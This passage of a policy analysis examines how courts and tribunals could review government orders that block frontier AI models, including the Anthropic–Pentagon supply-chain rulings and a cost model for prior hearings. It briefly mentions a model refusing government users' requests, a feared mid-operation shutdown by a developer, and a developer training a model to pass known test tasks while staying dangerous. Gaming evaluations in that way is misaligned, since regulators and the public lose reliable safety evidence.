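If a frontier model has a commercial life of six months, or about 182 days, an 18-day suspension, as long as the one in June, would use up 10% of it. A 45-day provisional order would use up 25%. If a final order followed on the last possible day and ran for its full 90 days, the two orders together would use up 74% before the first renewal.

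The six-month figure is an assumption, and evidence from 2026 points to both shorter and longer figures. One measure is how long a model stays the best available. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports data from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index of capability. The top model on that index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model has held the lead for about seven weeks. A 45-day order would cover almost all of that period.

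But a model can keep selling after a rival overtakes it. Developers may have more to fear from models that customers can download and run themselves. Since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. On that measure, a 45-day order would use up more than a third of a developer's lead over downloadable models.

A model's days on the market are probably not equally valuable either. Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about technology companies, estimates that between under 10% and about 40% of an AI model's customers still use it by the fifth month. If that is right, suspending a model in its first month costs far more than suspending it in its sixth. Anthropic received the June order three days after releasing Fable 5, so 10% may understate the harm. It may also overstate the harm, because some customers would have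 waited or used Anthropic's older models.

Delay can also harm the public. If a judge wrongly suspended a justified order for 45 days, attackers could use the model during that time. They could keep causing harm with whatever they had built long after the model stopped making money.

### Orders that end before a court rules

The Michigan power plant case shows that a court may rule long after a short order has expired. The J.H. Campbell plant was about to retire when the Department of Energy, citing possible electricity shortages that summer, ordered it on 23 May 2025 to stay available for 90 days. The appeals court in Washington heard the case in May 2026 and ruled on 11 September, more than a year after the order expired in August 2025. If an AI model's commercial life is six months, a developer facing the same delay would lose the equivalent of two such lives between filing its case and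 winning it.

In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the department may use its emergency power only when a risk of substantial harm calls for immediate action by the department rather than by the states. The court found no such emergency and cancelled the order, even though it had already expired.

Meanwhile, the department had kept renewing the order. The statute limits an order to 90 days if it conflicts with environmental law, but allows any number of renewals. By May 2026 the department had issued a fifth order for the plant, in force until 16 August. The Michigan Attorney General (2026) asked the department to reconsider that order in a filing of more than 90 pages. Other plants received similar orders. The department issued 21 emergency orders of all kinds between 1977 and 2024 and 61 in the following two years,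 according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*.

Michigan's victory did not close the plant immediately. Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency’* reported that keeping it open had already cost $259 million, which the owner wanted to recover from customers in Michigan and ten other states. Before the ruling, *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (Danis, 2026) had warned that customers would pay even if the court overturned the orders. A blocked AI developer would have nobody to pass such costs on to. The judgment still mattered because several lawsuits over other plants had been waiting for it.

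Federal courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to remedy. Michigan's case was not dismissed because both sides asked the court to treat the dispute as "capable of repetition, yet evading review", as the Yale Journal on Regulation explained before the ruling. This exception applies only when the order is too short for a court to finish reviewing it and the same party has reason to expect another one. In *Kingdomware v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court regarded even two years as too short, so a 90-day order against an AI model would easily be short enough.

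The exception would help a developer whose final order had expired. It would not allow an ordinary challenge to a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act if that order ended and no final order followed, because the exception cannot restore jurisdiction that the bill removes.

If the regulator withdraws an order before it expires, the developer would normally rely on the exception that Legion could have tried, which covers defendants who stop what they were doing but could start again. Courts want some evidence that the problem will come back. The Yale Journal on Regulation describes a visa case in which two people sued the State Department after waiting more than a year for decisions on their relatives' applications. The department decided both applications during the appeal, and the judges dismissed the case because nothing in the record showed that the exception applied.

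### Making short deadlines safer

Short deadlines can lead to rushed tests and weak records, but without them an order may outlast the model's commercial life. The simplest remedy is to extend deadlines for a good reason, and the important choice is who can do so. In aviation, the certificate holder can give up the fast timetable, which makes sense because the timetable exists for its benefit. Larkspur might also prefer to wait three weeks for a proper test. However, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) does not let a certificate holder give up the timetable to revive a deadline it has already missed.

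A regulator that wants more time should have to ask the reviewer. It could name the missing test and say how long the test will take. The reviewer could grant ten days for that test and restore low-risk customers' access to the model in the meantime.

Renewals need a different safeguard. The FRONTIER Act requires fresh findings, which would stop a Secretary from just changing the date on an old order, but the same Secretary writes every finding. Congress could require a judge's approval for restrictions on a model that last more than, say, 90 days in total. It could also let a pending lawsuit cover each renewal automatically, so that a developer would not have to sue again every three months.

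A ruling is harder to guarantee once an order has ended, because the Constitution limits federal courts to live disputes and Congress cannot remove that limit. But Congress could probably keep more disputes alive by letting developers claim one dollar from the government for an unlawful order. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a claim for such a token sum can keep a case going after the unlawful conduct has stopped. An independent board like the NTSB would avoid the problem, since the constitutional limit does not apply to agencies.

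At present, officials can end most lawsuits over an order by withdrawing it, which encourages them to drop a weak order quickly. If lawsuits continued after withdrawal, officials might decide to keep the order and defend it. Congress could preserve some of the incentive to withdraw by allowing the one-dollar claim only against orders that had lasted more than two weeks, so that officials who corrected a mistake within days would not have to defend it in court.

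## Who hears the challenge, how closely and on what evidence

The board that reviews emergency aviation orders can rule in five days partly because its judges hear aviation cases all year. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a comparable body for AI models. A legislature that wanted one would have to decide who should sit on it, how freely they could overrule the regulator, and what rules should apply to evidence that the developer may not see.

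### Four possible reviewers

| Reviewer | Independence | Technical knowledge | Speed | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official chosen by the regulator | Weak | Usually good | Days or weeks | Easy |
| Administrative law judge | Moderate, but the agency head can usually overrule | Varies | Months | Needs a clearance |
| Specialist tribunal | Depends on who appoints and dismisses members | Good, if engineers sit on it | Months, or days with an emergency procedure | Members need clearances |
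| General court | Strong | Weak without expert help | Often a year, but days for urgent orders | US federal judges need no clearance |

On the first day of an appeal, an official like the hearing officer in the FRONTIER Act can telephone the engineers who ran the disputed test. But the official is their colleague, so the review lacks independence, as internal appeals usually do.

Administrative law judges also work inside an agency, but they are used to hearing witnesses, and in formal hearings the APA forbids the agency's investigators to supervise them. The Supreme Court has weakened their position in the past decade. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), it held that only the President, a court or the agency's head could appoint the Securities and Exchange Commission's judges, whom agency staff had been appointing. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), it held that a Senate-confirmed superior in the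 executive branch must be able to review patent judges' decisions. The Secretary would therefore normally need the power to reverse an in-house judge's ruling for Larkspur.

In-house judges also cannot impose every kind of penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a hedge fund manager accused of fraud had a right to a jury trial before the commission could fine him. An AI regulator might likewise need a jury trial to fine a developer for lying about test results. A licence refusal probably would not require one, since it withholds permission rather than punishing anyone.

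Congress could have an independent board review AI decisions on the five-day timetable used in aviation, but it could not count on the members keeping their jobs after an unwelcome ruling. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the Supreme Court let the President keep two dismissed board members out of office while they sued, although the law allowed dismissal only for misconduct or similar reasons. One of them sat on the board that must approve the dismissal of an administrative law judge. That same month, President Trump removed the vice-chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which conducts the five-day aviation reviews.

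Federal judges hold office for life and no President can dismiss them, so they are the most independent reviewers available in the United States. Few could understand a test log without help, though they can appoint their own experts. A sensible compromise might be to send AI cases to one court with life-tenured judges, as Congress did for customs disputes, and give it a standing list of security-cleared engineers. The judges would then learn the subject over time.

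### A specialist tribunal at work

The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal hears challenges to decisions by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and several other regulators. A judge or senior lawyer chairs each panel of three, and the other two members may be economists, accountants or business people. If the CMA finds that a company has broken competition law, the tribunal can review the merits and replace the decision or change the fine, but it can only carry out judicial review when the CMA blocks a merger.

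The merger cases show that a limited review by experts can make a regulator's process fairer without changing the outcome. In November 2021 the CMA ordered Meta to sell Giphy, a library of animated images. The tribunal rejected most of Meta's challenge in June 2022, but it found that the CMA had wrongly withheld from Meta details of a rival's purchase of a similar business. The CMA reconsidered its decision and ordered the sale again in October.

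A similar tribunal for AI could include people who had run model evaluations. They would be hard to recruit, because many have worked for a leading developer, own shares in one or hope to join one. The tribunal would also need an emergency procedure. The Giphy ruling came more than six months after the CMA's decision, and many AI models would be out of date after such a delay. Members would need security clearances to see intelligence about foreign attackers.

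### Ireland's adjudicators

Ireland has proposed a different way to combine specialists and judges. Its draft law for enforcing the EU AI Act would let independent adjudicators impose fines after an investigation, according to a law-firm summary published by the business group EACCNY. The fines could reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. No sanction would take effect until the High Court confirmed it, and a company could appeal to that court within 28 days of receiving the adjudicator's decision. The summary covers the government's February 2026 outline of the law, so the details may have changed.

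Under most systems, a judge reviews a sanction only if the company sues. The Irish design brings every sanction before a judge, which should help small companies that cannot afford to sue. It also fits Ireland's constitution, which leaves most of the administration of justice to judges. But a court may confirm a fine as a formality when nobody contests it.

Waiting for confirmation does little harm when the sanction is a fine. Delaying an order to switch off a model would be dangerous, so a confirmation requirement would be safe only if the order took effect first and lapsed if it was not promptly confirmed. The Irish law also would not cover most decisions about frontier models, because the European Commission is responsible for those.

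### Law, facts, predictions and security

American courts scrutinize some parts of a decision more than others. They look most closely at questions about what the law means and least closely at predictions about foreign enemies.

Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, fishing companies objected to paying for federal observers on their boats. The Supreme Court used the case to end a forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges may still find the agency's view persuasive, especially if it has been consistent and draws on expertise.

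Congress can give an agency discretion. If a law tells the regulator to set "appropriate" safety limits, a court decides the scope of that discretion and leaves choices within it to the regulator. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), judges may also defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own unclear regulation. An AI regulator could therefore get more deference by putting a disputed term in its own rules than by relying on the statute.

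Some lawyers think judges still defer to agencies on statutes without admitting it. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks en Banc D.C. Circuit to Rehear Case* (2025) accuses a panel of this in a dispute over permits for refrigerant gases, in which the group's client had lost about 30% of its market share. The group was trying to overturn its client's defeat, so its account is one-sided. Still, the case shows how easily a broad grant of discretion can look like the old deference.

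A court reviewing a factual finding asks whether the agency's records support it. The court does not usually hear new witnesses or run new tests. A regulator that confused two versions of a model would probably lose on that point, provided the developer had raised it and the records showed the mistake.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court held that judges should be especially deferential when an agency makes a scientific prediction at the edge of current knowledge. Nuclear regulators had assumed that permanently buried waste would release nothing harmful. Forecasts of how criminals might use an AI model are clearly the same kind of prediction. But the nuclear regulators had openly discussed the uncertainty and explained why they accepted it, so the case is less help to an agency that ignores the uncertainty in its predictions.

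Courts defer most to security judgements. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer at a submarine base lost his job because the Navy refused him a clearance, and the US Supreme Court held that an outside board could not review the merits of that refusal. But even this deference has limits. In 2021 a federal judge suspended the Pentagon's listing of the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The judge found insufficient evidence for the listing, which relied largely on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder.

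### One test result at each level

Larkspur's 6 successful attacks in 100 trials are just above the published limit of 5, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A model with a true success rate of exactly 5% would produce 6 or more successes in about 38% of such tests. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 2% to 13%. Larkspur's own figure of 2 in 100 for the current version is also uncertain, since the true rate could be as high as 7%.

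| Disputed point | How a US court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| Does the limit apply to the version tested or the version on sale? | Decides for itself if a statute sets the limit, and may defer if the regulator's own rule does |
| Which version did the testers run? | Checks the records |
| Is 6 in 100 enough to show a breach? | Accepts the regulator's answer if it dealt with the margin of error |
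| Would real attackers do better than the testers? | Defers heavily |
| Does a foreign group plan to use the model? | Defers most of all |

The third point best shows the difference between judicial review and merits review. A cautious regulator might refuse the licence unless it was confident that the true rate was below 5%, while a more permissive one might refuse only if it was confident that the rate was above 5%. A court would probably accept either policy if the law allowed it and the regulator had explained it. It would be much less likely to accept a refusal if the regulator had not mentioned the margin of error.

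A merits tribunal could choose between the two policies itself, and could also order 1,000 trials on the current version. If 20 of them succeeded, the plausible range for the success rate would narrow to roughly 1% to 3%, leaving much less to dispute. In a dispute like this one, the power to order a better test may help both sides more than any legal standard.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designations

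Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon are the best test so far of how much courts defer to security officials about an AI model. They concerned procurement decisions, not licences. The government never refused Anthropic permission to release its Claude models, and the company could still sell them to the public. A government has more freedom in choosing its own suppliers than in deciding what everyone else may use. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose its contractors, but objected to its applying a rarely used security law to an American company.

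The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or consider using the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model.

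After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Formal notices under two statutes followed on 4 March. Anthropic challenged both notices on 9 March, in different courts because one of the statutes sends all challenges to the D.C. Circuit.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
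|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final words of the list of threats | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Where Anthropic sued | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Request to suspend the designation | Granted after 17 days | Refused after 30 days |
| Main ruling | Anthropic won, 27 August | The government won, 25 September |

The lawsuits narrowed the government's position before either court gave its main ruling. Hegseth had announced a ban on all commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic. But Justice Department lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Officials may threaten broader restrictions on social media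 than their lawyers will defend in court.

### The California ruling

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that courts owe deference on national security, but found very little support for the designation. The government's whole explanation was a four-page memo written after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements.

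The memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The company also could not quietly update an installed model. It would have to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test first. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque.

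The remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic. The memo had counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Judge Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, in violation of the First Amendment. Their other conduct supported her view. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before calling it a danger. The day after he signed the designation, the official who had written the memo told Anthropic in an email about a contract that "we are very close here".

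She also held that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting, that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the designation was arbitrary. Hegseth's wider ban on contractors went beyond the statute altogether. Anthropic lost its claim that the government had acted wholly beyond its powers, and its claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the ban.

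Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the military's uncertainty about a supplier that wanted a say over lawful operations. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case. The objection has some force, because a commander needs to know what a system will do. But that uncertainty is a good reason to buy a different model, which Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to do.

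### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had been more cautious from the start. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the second designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. Even on this faster schedule, the main ruling came 200 days after Anthropic sued.

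In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the same three D.C. Circuit judges then upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed a particular use in an overseas operation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

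Much depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that it must mean something hostile because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". The majority replied that the word also has neutral senses and that the law concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motive. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority accepted the California court's finding of no bad motive as reasonable but considered it irrelevant under the broader statute.

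The law also requires the Secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic's lawyer told the judges that the Pentagon could simply stop buying the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority thought the Secretary could choose to stop using Claude altogether rather than slowly review each system that used it. It also doubted that the label had harmed the company much, since reports put Anthropic's value at more than $900 billion.

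Judge Henderson, who dissented, read "manipulate" as deliberate subversion or deception, in keeping with the words around it. Henderson warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The National Law Review's lawyers give the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills. Such a company could "deny" the government access, and might therefore qualify as a risk. No court has gone that far, but the majority's definition does not seem to rule it out.

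The different statutes explain most of the conflict between the two courts. But both courts also had to decide whether officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which does not depend on how Congress defined a supply-chain risk. Judge Lin relied on what officials had said and done. The majority in Washington saw a failed negotiation over a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety.

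The two courts also treated some of the same events differently. The best-documented refusal happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Judge Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop Claude's use in the overseas operation. Its chief executive had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the appeals court for counting such refusals against the company after it had resolved them. The courts probably differed because the appeals court majority deferred more to officials, asking whether they could reasonably be worried, while Judge Lin asked whether the evidence showed a real danger of sabotage.

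The most troubling part of the ruling for a developer is the majority's holding that, given the need for speed, it was enough to hear from Anthropic after the designation. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic adds that the judges excused missing steps because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" the decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If courts apply that reasoning widely, the officials who most need to hear the other side will find it easiest to justify not doing so. Judge Lin, ruling on the parallel designation, held that the procedural errors did matter.

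On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks this one is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

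Both rulings stand for now. The California court has permanently barred the government from enforcing the first designation, but the second still keeps Claude out of Pentagon contract work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. An official with two overlapping powers can therefore keep a restriction in place even if a court blocks the use of one.

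A developer contesting a licence refusal would have some advantages that Anthropic lacked. The regulator could not claim to be merely choosing a supplier, and a ban on public sales would damage the developer far more than the loss of military work. But the regulator would be predicting harm to the public, and a judge might be even more reluctant to overrule it.

### Evidence the developer cannot see

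Judge Lin could test the Pentagon's reasons because both sides had the memo and the emails. Even so, Anthropic received the formal determination under section 4713 only on 19 March, ten days after it sued. A case that depended on intercepted messages or a spy's report would be much harder to contest.

The simplest method is to show the evidence to the judge ex parte and in camera, meaning without the other side and in private. Section 756.3 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export rules allows this whenever an export decision rests wholly or partly on classified information, but it also states that it creates no right to court review. Since most export decisions are exempt from review under the APA, the rule matters mainly in the few cases courts can still hear, such as constitutional claims.

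Hearing evidence in private protects sources well, but nobody who sees it has both the knowledge and the motive to spot a mistake. In 2005, San Francisco police arrested Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian student at Stanford, as she was on her way to a flight, because her name was on the No Fly List. The government fought for years to keep its reasons secret. A trial in 2013 revealed that an FBI agent had put her on the list by filling in a form the wrong way round. A judge reading a secret file about Larkspur could easily miss a similar mistake, such as a report that confused Larkspur's model with a rival's.

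Courts sometimes avoid the problem by deciding without the secret material, which works only if the public evidence is strong enough. When TikTok challenged the law that required its sale or closure, the government gave the Supreme Court classified evidence that the company could not see. The Court ruled for the government in January 2025 without considering that evidence, and Justice Gorsuch wrote separately to welcome that choice.

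Another method is to give the developer an unclassified summary. The main criticism is that the side defending the decision writes it. In the foreign-investment cases, for example, the government's letters may describe a concern without the facts behind it. A judge who has read both the summary and the classified evidence can reduce this problem by ordering a fuller summary. In American criminal trials, a substitute for classified evidence must leave the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence, and the judge can dismiss charges if the government will not provide one. An AI law could adopt a milder rule that bars a regulator from relying on secret evidence if it refuses to provide a fair summary.

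Under that rule, if the only proof of an imminent attack came from a spy inside the group planning it, the regulator would have to endanger the spy or lose the case. In such a case, a judge could be allowed to keep a short emergency order in force while both sides looked for another way to prove the point.

Security-cleared lawyers can see the evidence and challenge it in a closed hearing. But they usually cannot discuss it with their client, whose engineers are the most likely to notice a technical error. Clearing one of Larkspur's engineers as well would help more than clearing a third lawyer. The government also controls who gets a clearance. In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to suspend clearances at WilmerHale, the law firm that later represented Anthropic against the Pentagon. A federal judge struck the order down that May, and the government appealed.

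The UK uses special advocates, who are security-cleared barristers appointed by the government's chief law officer. They represent the excluded party's interests in the closed part of a case and can argue that the government should disclose more. Once they have read the secret material, they generally cannot discuss it with that party without permission. Special advocates have complained about this for years, because they may not know which claims the excluded party could disprove. A barrister might see a claim that Larkspur's model wrote a particular virus and be unable to ask Larkspur whether the model existed on that date.

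British judges have softened the rule for people under severe restrictions. In *Home Secretary v AF* (2009), the House of Lords held that a terrorism suspect confined by a control order must be told enough about the allegations to give the special advocate useful instructions. A company that had lost a licence might not be told as much. The closest American equivalent to special advocates is a panel of outside experts who advise the secret court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance. Some are chosen for their knowledge of technology, and an AI law could use a similar panel to supply the technical skill that special advocates often lack.

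Secrecy can also prevent review entirely. Under section 3252, the Pentagon may limit what it discloses about a designation, and if it does, "no action undertaken by the agency head under such authority" is open to review in any federal court. An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, argued that this bar might cover only the decision to withhold information, and that Anthropic had several ways around it even if it covered more. Judge Lin did rule on the designation, but legislators writing AI laws should still avoid such wording because it gives an agency an incentive to hide its reasons.

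### The developer's own secrets

Developers also have material they want to keep from the other people in a case. Larkspur might need to show the court its safeguards, its training methods or a list of prompts that still defeat the current version. Publishing the safeguards or training methods would help its competitors, and publishing the prompts would help attackers.

Courts have long experience protecting trade secrets. A US judge can issue a protective order that limits who may see a document and what they may do with it. The UK Competition Appeal Tribunal uses "confidentiality rings", which let named lawyers and outside experts read sensitive papers but usually exclude the companies' own staff. A ring for an AI model would need stricter rules, because a leaked pricing document loses its value within a year or two, while anyone who copied model weights could keep using them. In most cases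 the reviewer should let experts test the model on the developer's computers, without taking a copy of the weights.

The problem is harder when the relevant secrets belong to a rival. Anthropic's best argument in June was that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. If the proof had been in a competitor's confidential test results, Anthropic would have needed some access to them. In the Giphy case, the regulator mishandled a similar conflict by withholding a rival's confidential information from Meta.

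Developers can abuse confidentiality as well. A company might mark an embarrassing safety result as a trade secret, even though competitors would learn nothing from it except that the model was unsafe. The reviewer should decide line by line what is confidential and publish a version of its ruling that customers can understand. It could withhold the details of a flaw until the developer had fixed it.

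Test questions also need protection, although they are neither state secrets nor the developer's property. If the regulator gave Larkspur the tasks behind the 6 successful attacks, the company could train its next model to refuse those tasks while leaving it just as dangerous in other respects. If the regulator withheld them, Larkspur could not prove that the scoring was wrong. The regulator could disclose the tasks it had used and replace them before the next test. That would cost money and make results harder to compare from year to year, but the developer could check the evidence without seeing the next test's tasks in advance.

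## Weighing accountability, regulatory discretion and security

A regulator can mistakenly block a safe model, which costs the developer sales and deprives customers of a useful tool, or allow a dangerous one, which exposes the public to harm. A court can correct either mistake, but courts take time and judges make mistakes too. Whether officials should act at once or wait for a hearing therefore depends on how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and how long each kind of hearing takes.

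### A comparison of expected costs

Five symbols are enough for a rough comparison:

- *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, given what officials know on the first day.
- *H* is the expected harm to the public for each day that a dangerous model runs.
- *B* is the loss for each day that a safe model is off the market, including its customers' losses.
- *D* is the number of days a judge takes to rule if officials must go to court before blocking the model.
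- *T* is the number of days a safe model stays off the market if officials block it first and a reviewer rules later.

This comparison assumes for now that the judge or reviewer always rules correctly. If officials must go to court first, losses arise only when a dangerous model runs until the ruling, so the expected loss is *p* × *H* × *D*. If officials can act first, losses arise only when a safe model stays off until the ruling, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *B* × *T*.

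Here is an example with invented numbers. Officials think there is a 20% chance that Larkspur's model is dangerous. If it is, there is a 1% chance each day of an attack costing $10 billion, so *H*, the expected harm per day, is $100 million. Blocking a safe model costs $10 million a day. A judge would need 5 days to rule before officials could block the model, and a review after a block would take 45 days.

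- Court first: 0.2 × $100 million × 5 = $100 million
- Order first: 0.8 × $10 million × 45 = $360 million

The prior hearing is much cheaper. But if the later review took only 7 days, the cost of acting first would fall to $56 million, and the immediate order would be the better choice.

The order-first design has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *BT* / (*BT* + *HD*). The table gives that break-even probability for the same invented values of *H* and *B*.

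| Review after a block takes | Prior hearing takes 1 day | Prior hearing takes 5 days | Prior hearing takes 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 41% | 12% | 3% |
| 45 days | 82% | 47% | 18% |
| 200 days | 95% | 80% | 50% |

The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, even on an expedited schedule. When later review is that slow, officials would have to be 80% sure of the danger before issuing an immediate order was better than holding a five-day hearing first. A prior hearing is also usually the better choice if a judge can rule within a day.

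The result depends heavily on the size of the possible disaster. If the attack would cost $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, the 47% in the middle of the table falls to just under 1%. Many disagreements about emergency powers are probably disagreements about *H*, which nobody can measure well. Money is also a poor measure of some outcomes, such as people permanently losing control of AI systems.

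*B* is hard to measure too, because a mistaken block can damage security. During the June shutdown, Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian, argued in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the blocked models might make people safer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. If a block stops defenders from finding such flaws, *B* should include the attacks they would have prevented. But the ability to find flaws also helps attackers, so *B* and *H* may rise together.

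### When the reviewer is wrong

Real reviewers sometimes lift justified blocks. Let *a* be the chance that a reviewer lifts an unjustified block, *m* the chance of lifting a justified one, and *p* the share of blocks that are justified. If mistaken blocks and mistaken approvals would last equally long, review reduces the overall loss only when *a* / *m* is greater than *pH* / ((1 − *p*)*B*).

If *H* and *B* stay the same and only 20% of a regulator's blocks are justified, the reviewer has to be more than 2.5 times as likely to lift an unjustified block as a justified one, which a competent court should manage. If 80% are justified, the reviewer has to be more than 40 times as likely. A court that lifted 60% of the unjustified blocks could then lift at most 1.5% of the justified ones.

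This is a good argument for deferring to a careful regulator, but an equally good one against deferring to a careless or vindictive regulator, whose blocks are less often justified. A judge cannot know what share of a regulator's blocks are justified, but can look for signs, such as whether officials wrote down their reasons before or after they acted. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the danger of review, since officials who lose in court can often issue a new order on better evidence.

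The calculation leaves out how officials behave when they expect a lawsuit. They might rerun a doubtful test or decide not to block a dangerous model. Supporters of strong review expect the extra testing to matter more, while supporters of wide discretion worry that dangerous models will go unblocked.

### The case for strong review

The Center for American Progress is most concerned about favouritism and retaliation. It imagines a president who restricts one company's model while approving the model of a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested. It also warns that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release. An internal appeal would be nearly useless in either case, because the official hearing it would serve the same president. The Pentagon litigation gives these fears some support. Judge Lin found that officials had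 punished Anthropic for its criticism, although the D.C. Circuit's majority viewed the dispute as only a failed negotiation.

The libertarian Cato Institute reached a similar conclusion in a June 2026 commentary on the export order. It argued that companies should be able to find out the rules before they act, and that officials should use only powers they clearly have. It also wanted the government to treat like cases alike, so if Fable 5's hacking abilities justified an order, developers of comparable models should have received letters too.

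A court could check that claim by comparing test results. But a regulator has to start with one developer, and one developer's flaw may be discovered weeks before another's. Unequal treatment is therefore a good reason to demand an explanation, but it is weak evidence of bias until officials have had time to act against the others.

Cato also makes an economic argument, quoting an Atlantic Council report that calls the rule of law the most influential factor for long-term growth. That claim is about whole countries and is weak evidence of how one review procedure would affect investment in AI. Anthropic was reportedly valued at more than $900 billion in the year that the Pentagon blacklisted it and the Commerce Department took two of its models off the market. Large investors do not seem to have been deterred, though investors in a small developer with one product might reasonably be more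 nervous.

Two days before the export order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) for the government to be able to stop or reverse a model's release, much as aviation regulators can with aircraft. The power would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" in its use.

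Amodei also proposed that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. A blocked developer might then be entitled to use its own model to prepare its case.

Anthropic's framework, published with the essay, set out several ways to limit the regulator's power (Anthropic, 2026). It suggested that a regulator could act only on specific failures, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger. In an imminent catastrophe, officials could impose a temporary remedy that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. That option is close to the combined design of an immediate order followed by a judge's decision within a week, and it was better than the court-first rule in the bill Anthropic later circulated.

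When the essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In October, critics of Anthropic's draft bill instead accused the company of wanting rules too weak to stop its own models.

### The case for wide discretion

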